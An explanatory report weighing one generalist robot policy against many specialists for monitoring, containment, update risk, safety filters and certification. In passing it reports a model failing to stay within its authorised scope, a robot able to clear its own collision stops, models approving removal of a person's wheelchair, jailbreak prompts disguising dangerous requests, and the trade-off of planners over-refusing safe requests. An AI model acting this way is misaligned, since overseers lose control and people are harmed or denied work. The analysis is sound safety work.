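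An early alarm prevents a failure only if the fallback works. In demonstrations by Podolinsky and colleagues, the software paused the policy, moved the gripper towards the right target and then let the policy continue. This kept a bowl out of the wrong compartment in simulation and helped a real robot pick up a mushroom it would have missed. The researchers did not measure how often such corrections succeed. VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, which could help in choosing between a retry and a full stop. On unfamiliar real tasks, however, its top prediction was only 8% more accurate than always predicting the most common type.

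### Are specialists more predictable?

A specialist is easier to monitor. If a robot only inserts one kind of plug, an unusual camera image or internal state is a good reason to stop. *SAFE* points out that stopping for anything unusual is too strict for a generalist, which should be able to handle scenes and tasks it hasn't seen. Collecting 99 successful runs to calibrate a detector for one task takes about five and a half hours at 200 seconds a run. Doing the same for a thousand tasks would take about 230 days, and each new task would start without a valid threshold.

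A specialist's behaviour may be no more regular than a generalist's. The three policies that Liao and colleagues mapped were each fine-tuned for one task, yet their scores still depended on a few inches of object position and on an unexpected interaction between camera and table height. In the Toyota experiments, single-task networks often handled changes such as new lighting less well than fine-tuned copies of a generalist did. A buyer who tested such a specialist only in its usual setting could therefore be more surprised by its behaviour under new lighting than the owner of a generalist would be.

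Conventional controllers have a stronger claim to predictability. Sung and colleagues note that calibrated industrial systems typically repeat a movement to within a fraction of a millimetre, while published tests of generalists include placement errors of centimetres. But those industrial systems rely on engineered rules and stable surroundings, and often need reprogramming or recalibration when the product changes. Learned specialists can also reach sub-millimetre accuracy in structured settings, so controlling the setting accounts for much of the precision.

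To separate the effect of the policy from that of its setting, researchers could put a generalist and a specialist in the same workcell, give both the same fixed instruction, and test them under the same sample of conditions. They would then predict each policy's results under other conditions and compare the prediction errors. If the errors were similar, the specialist's advantage in predictability would come from its narrower range of work, which a generalist's owner could match by restricting its use. The generalist would still carry one additional risk, because it could competently perform a task other than the one it was given.

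## Is one shared policy easier or harder to contain, correct and certify than many?

A policy trained only to sort brackets can still injure someone by dropping one, but nobody can instruct it to use a kitchen knife. A generalist that has also learned to prepare food keeps that ability even when it is deployed only to sort brackets. Reed and colleagues gave a similar warning about Gato in 2022, noting that behaviour learned in one setting, such as fighting in an arcade game, could transfer to the wrong one. Developers can't simply remove this transfer, because it is also a reason for training a generalist.

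The owner of a shared policy has only one network to correct. Suppose a company finds that its robots move too fast near people's hands. If it uses twenty specialists, it has to retrain and reinstall twenty networks, and it may miss one. With a generalist, one round of training can fix the fault in every task. The company also has one version to track, one set of logs to read and one place to block a dangerous request.

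Blocking an ability is less secure than never training it. A company can tell a generalist not to use knives, or filter out requests that mention them, but a cleverly worded request may get past both safeguards. A specialist that has never trained with knives doesn't need those safeguards.

### Drexler's argument for bounded services

The case for many limited systems is older than the current robot models. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that general ability could come from a large collection of AI services, and objected to picturing very capable AI as a single mind that pursues a goal. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time, and contrasts it with an agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely. For example, a route-planning service finishes once it delivers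 a route. Its task doesn't reward it for gaining more computing power or staying switched on.

Dividing the work also allows checks between the parts. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) makes this point about software agents. The planner may produce a nonsensical step, but the component that passes on its requests can reject any that are malformed or break a rule. In a household robot, that component could reject every request involving the stove, but it would not catch a correctly formatted request to throw away the wrong letter.

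One reply is that customers would join separate, bounded services into agents. Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that systems which act for themselves will outcompete passive tools, partly because nobody has to approve each step. Bounding a service also doesn't prevent misuse, since a bounded service could still design a poison on request. Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts that services could be safer and easier to control, but is still concerned about malicious use and the difficulty of making AI systems aim at broadly good outcomes.

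Drexler's distinction between services and agents is different from the distinction between many networks and one. When someone asks π0.7 to load an air fryer within five minutes, it acts as a service because the result and the time are bounded, even though the same weights can also fold laundry. Twenty specialists under a planner with an open-ended goal would together be an agent. His argument therefore supports limits on each job more than it supports separate networks. Separate networks do add some protection, because a network that lacks an ability still lacks it if the limits on the job fail.

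Those limits can fail when a general reasoning model is in charge. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A robot's planner can exceed its instructions in more ways than a VLA can, because it writes code and calls tools. Operators can reduce the risk by withholding tools. For instance, AMP1 could clear its own collision stops only because its software included a command for doing so.

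### One faulty update or twenty

Suppose a company updates 20 specialist policies, and each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{20} \approx 0.18$$

Now suppose the company updates one shared policy instead. The update again has a 1% chance of a serious fault, but the fault would affect every task.

| | 20 independent updates | One shared update |
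|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault in at least one task | 18% | 1% |
| Chance of a fault in exactly one task | 17% | 0% |
| Chance of a fault in all 20 tasks | Practically zero | 1% |
| Expected number of faulty tasks | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The expected number of faulty tasks is the same, so the choice depends on how the damage grows with that number. If investigating a fault takes the same work however many tasks it affects, the shared policy requires much less work, because it has a fault far less often. Specialists are better for a warehouse that can do one job by hand for a week, but not all twenty. If the damage grows with the square of the number of faulty tasks, the expected damage is about 0.24 units with specialists and 4 with the shared policy, about 17 times as much.

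Real specialists are rarely this independent. Amin and colleagues fine-tuned their π*0.6 specialists from the same pretrained model, so a fault in that model could reach all of them. The Toyota researchers made their scaling mistake during pretraining, and the fine-tuned copies inherited it. If 0.3 percentage points of each specialist's 1% risk in the example came from a shared starting model, the chance of a fault in at least one task would fall to about 13%, but the chance of a fault in all twenty would rise to 0.3%.

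Some faults in a shared policy affect every task, but an update can also damage one task while improving others. With practice, the policy that Korniak and colleagues trained got better at picking up objects on average but worse at picking up wine bottles. If faults that damage only one task are common, the 1% in the table is far too low.

A company can limit the damage from either kind by installing an update on a few robots first. Ten robots that each do 50 jobs a day complete 500 jobs daily, so a fault that shows up in one job in 200 has a 92% chance of appearing on the first day, while the rest of the fleet still runs the old version. This works less well for a fault that appears only in rare conditions. If the company goes back to the old version of a shared policy, it also loses the improvements to the other nineteen tasks.

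### The cost of retesting

A tester has to check only one task after an update to a specialist, but every task after an update to a shared policy, even if the developers only meant to change one.

Showing a success rate above 99% takes about 20 hours per task, so testing 20 tasks takes about 17 days of robot time. A company that fixes one task every month would need about ten days of testing a year with specialists and about 200 with a shared policy, because each fix to the shared policy means retesting all 20 tasks. Ten robots working in parallel would cut the 17 days to less than two, but someone would still have to reset the scenes. The shared policy needs no extra testing only when all 20 tasks need an update at once.

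Testing many tasks also produces false alarms. If a tester compares the old and new versions on 20 tasks, using a two-sided test at the usual 5% level for each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one task will look significantly worse even if the update changed nothing. The tester can retest that task or demand stronger evidence, but both require more trials.

The wine-bottle result shows that it is unsafe to skip these tests and assume an update didn't affect the other tasks. Developers can avoid some of the testing by correcting the instructions or the planner instead of the weights. They can also give each task its own small set of weights, so that an update for one task doesn't affect the others, which restores part of the separation between specialists.

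### A limit that doesn't depend on the policy

For some dangers, engineers can rely on a safety filter, which checks each action before the robot carries it out, instead of on the policy. A common design, the control barrier function, limits how fast the robot may approach a boundary:

$$v \le \gamma\,(d - d_{\min})$$

Here v is the speed at which the robot approaches a person, d is the distance between them, d_min is the minimum distance and γ is a gain that sets how sharply the robot must slow down. With a minimum distance of 0.5 metres, a robot 1 metre away and a gain of 1 per second, the cap on v is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 metres a second. At 0.75 metres it is 0.25 metres a second, and at 0.5 metres it is zero.

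If the policy proposes 0.3 metres a second at a distance of 1 metre, the filter leaves the action alone. If the policy proposes 0.8, the filter reduces it to 0.5. For an arm with many joints, the filter looks for the permitted action closest to the proposed one:

$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u}\; \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot d(u) \ge -\gamma\,(d - d_{\min})$$

Here u_policy is the policy's proposed command, u* is the command the robot carries out, and ḋ(u) is the rate at which the distance would change under command u. The filter can therefore slow the arm's movement towards the person while still letting it move sideways at full speed.

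If the person stands still and the policy always commands a speed above the cap, the distance after t seconds is 0.5 + 0.5e^{−t} metres. It is about 0.68 metres after one second and 0.57 after two, and it never reaches 0.5.

This calculation uses no information about the network that proposed the action. The same filter can therefore protect a person from one generalist or from twenty specialists, and the guarantee still holds when any of them is updated. Engineers have to prove only once that the filter works, so they don't have to retest for this danger after each update. They still have to retest the policy's success rate, because slowing the arm can put it in situations that were not in the policy's training data.

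The guarantee depends on the distance measurement. If the sensor reads 10 centimetres too far, the robot can come within 0.4 metres of the person. If the sensor is a camera with a learned person detector, the filter fails whenever the detector misses someone. The person's movement also matters, because someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second covers 64 centimetres in the 0.4 seconds a robot might need to react and stop. If that person is 1 metre away, the formula would require the robot to back away at 1.1 metres a second, which a fixed arm may be unable to do. Engineers therefore have to choose a larger minimum distance where people walk about.

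### Harms that a distance limit can't express

This limit would prevent a robot from handing anyone a cup of tea, because a handover takes place at less than half a metre. But it would let the robot leave a can of flammable liquid on a hot stove when nobody is nearby. A distance limit applies in the same way whether the object is safe or dangerous, and whether the person is an adult or a child.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025) uses the term semantic safety for dangers that depend on what a situation means. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues) gives two examples, a box that is too heavy to lift and a cup of hot coffee that nobody should hand to a child. Engineers could add a weight limit for the box. For the coffee, the robot has to recognise the drink, judge that it is hot and notice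 that the person is a child, and each step requires a learned model that can be wrong.

Some harms involve no dangerous movement. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, describes tests in which AI models overwhelmingly approved a command for a robot to take away someone's wheelchair, crutch or cane. A robot could do that while staying within every limit on speed and force. It can also cause harm by failing to act, for example by leaving a burner on after cooking.

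Sermanet et al. propose governing such cases with a constitution, a written set of rules that people can read and edit. Rules generated from data gave the best alignment rate on their benchmark, 84.3%, compared with rules written by people or no rules. A company can give the same constitution to every planner it uses, whether the planner commands one policy or twenty. But roughly one case in six is still wrong at that rate, so a constitution can't replace the filter.

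The rules also help only if the model detects the hazard. *IS-Bench* (2025) tested AI planners on simulated household tasks and found that they could follow explicit safety requirements but often failed to recognise risks on their own. When the prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason about safety first, its score for taking precautions before a risky step rose from 30.3% to 62.9%. However, planners given this kind of prompt completed fewer tasks. Newer models probably do better, but the trade-off is likely to remain, because a planner that checks more carefully for dangers will also stop for more harmless things.

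### Google DeepMind's safety evaluations

Google DeepMind relies on a reasoning model to catch dangers of this kind. For Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, that model was ER 2. Hansen and Xu report that it outperformed its predecessor and other leading models on two safety benchmarks. One tests whether a model respects physical constraints when it reasons about a task, and the other whether it detects people nearby. These scores don't show how often a moving robot will stop in time, and Hansen and Xu give no failure rate for the test in which ER 2 halted a humanoid.

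Parada gives no score for ASIMOV-Agentic, the benchmark that tests whether a planner refuses unsafe tool calls and defers to a person. Even with a score, a buyer would need to know how often the planner refuses safe requests, because a planner that refused everything would never make an unsafe call.

Deferral has a drawback too. If the planner makes 300 decisions in a ten-minute job and asks for help with 1% of them, it interrupts someone three times. A supervisor of twenty such robots would get six requests a minute and would soon start approving them without checking.

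Google DeepMind is more cautious in its terms than in its announcements. Its model documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work. This includes healthcare, transport and other areas where safety procedures are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Many useful jobs near people come close to that description, so a customer who wants a robot to stop reliably for a person needs a separate system to do that.

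In November 2026, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5. It is an open collection of requests that disguise something dangerous as something harmless. The newer Gemini 4 Argon, which now supervises the robot's decisions, resisted far more of these requests than ER 2 did, but press reports differ on the company's figures. Infobae reports 99.5% for Argon and 82% for ER 2, while UA.News, relaying Ars Technica, reports 98.8% and 73.5% and says the collection contains 1,500 prompts. The two pairs may come from different parts of the test. In both, the share of dangerous requests that Argon failed to resist is less than a twentieth of ER 2's.

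Even a failure rate of 1.2% would mean that 18 of the 1,500 prompts worked. An attacker needs only one, and can reuse it on every robot with the same supervising model. This is the correlated fault from the earlier example, but here someone is deliberately looking for it. Separate specialists don't help if one planner commands them all, but a bracket-sorting policy that takes no text input can't be attacked through prompts. It can still be attacked through its cameras. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that robots tested by Robocurve exceeded an accepted level of risk in 27% of tests, and in 88% when the researchers deliberately blurred the camera images.

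Gemini Robotics 2.5 also checks the robot's reasoning for hazards while the robot works. According to Infobae, safe task completion rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. Without the starting rates, these figures don't show whether the robot is safe enough to work beside people.

Știrile ProTV reports that Google DeepMind trained the model to recognise people, babies and pets, as well as fire and chemical risks. According to the outlet, the company says the model can refuse dangerous instructions and ask for human help. Neither Știrile ProTV nor Infobae reports how often the model asks for help when it should.

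### What the rules require

The European Union's main law for robots as machines is the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. Its safety requirements include three for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that operate with some autonomy. The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must allow data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems to be recorded and kept for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

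A safety filter can limit a robot to a set range of movements, but it can't limit a generalist to a task, because putting a plate in the dishwasher may take much the same movements as putting it in the bin. A specialist comes with a defined task. The maker of a generalist could define one by having the policy accept only a fixed list of instructions, but would then have to show that it does nothing else, even when it misunderstands an instruction.

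The Regulation also requires an outside body to assess any self-evolving system based on machine learning that performs a safety function, such as detecting people to stop the arm. It doesn't define "self-evolving", so manufacturers can dispute whether the term covers a network whose weights don't change after sale. They can avoid the question by giving the safety function to a conventional filter, which is one practical reason to keep that function out of the learned policy.

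The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, with a way to stop the system safely. An AI system in a product is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment under the EU safety laws listed in the Act and the system is either a safety component or the product itself. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in such products, and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment.

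ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and part 2 its installation. The standard sets requirements for safety functions such as emergency stops and speed limits, whatever kind of software plans the movements. These functions commonly have to meet "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

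Testing alone could hardly show that a learned policy has less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the 3/n rule, the test would have to run for three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about four months of nonstop work by a thousand robots, and any update to the weights would restart the count. By contrast, engineers can calculate the failure rate of a simple stop circuit from the known reliability of its parts. Reichwein (2026), founder of the company AI², argues in *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer* that robots' abilities and the safety framework are moving in opposite directions, and sees this as the central commercial question.

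The standard covers industrial robots but not consumer products, so a company that certifies a generalist for a car plant can't reuse that certification for the same weights in a home kitchen. It would need a new assessment of different hazards, including children, pets and hot pans.
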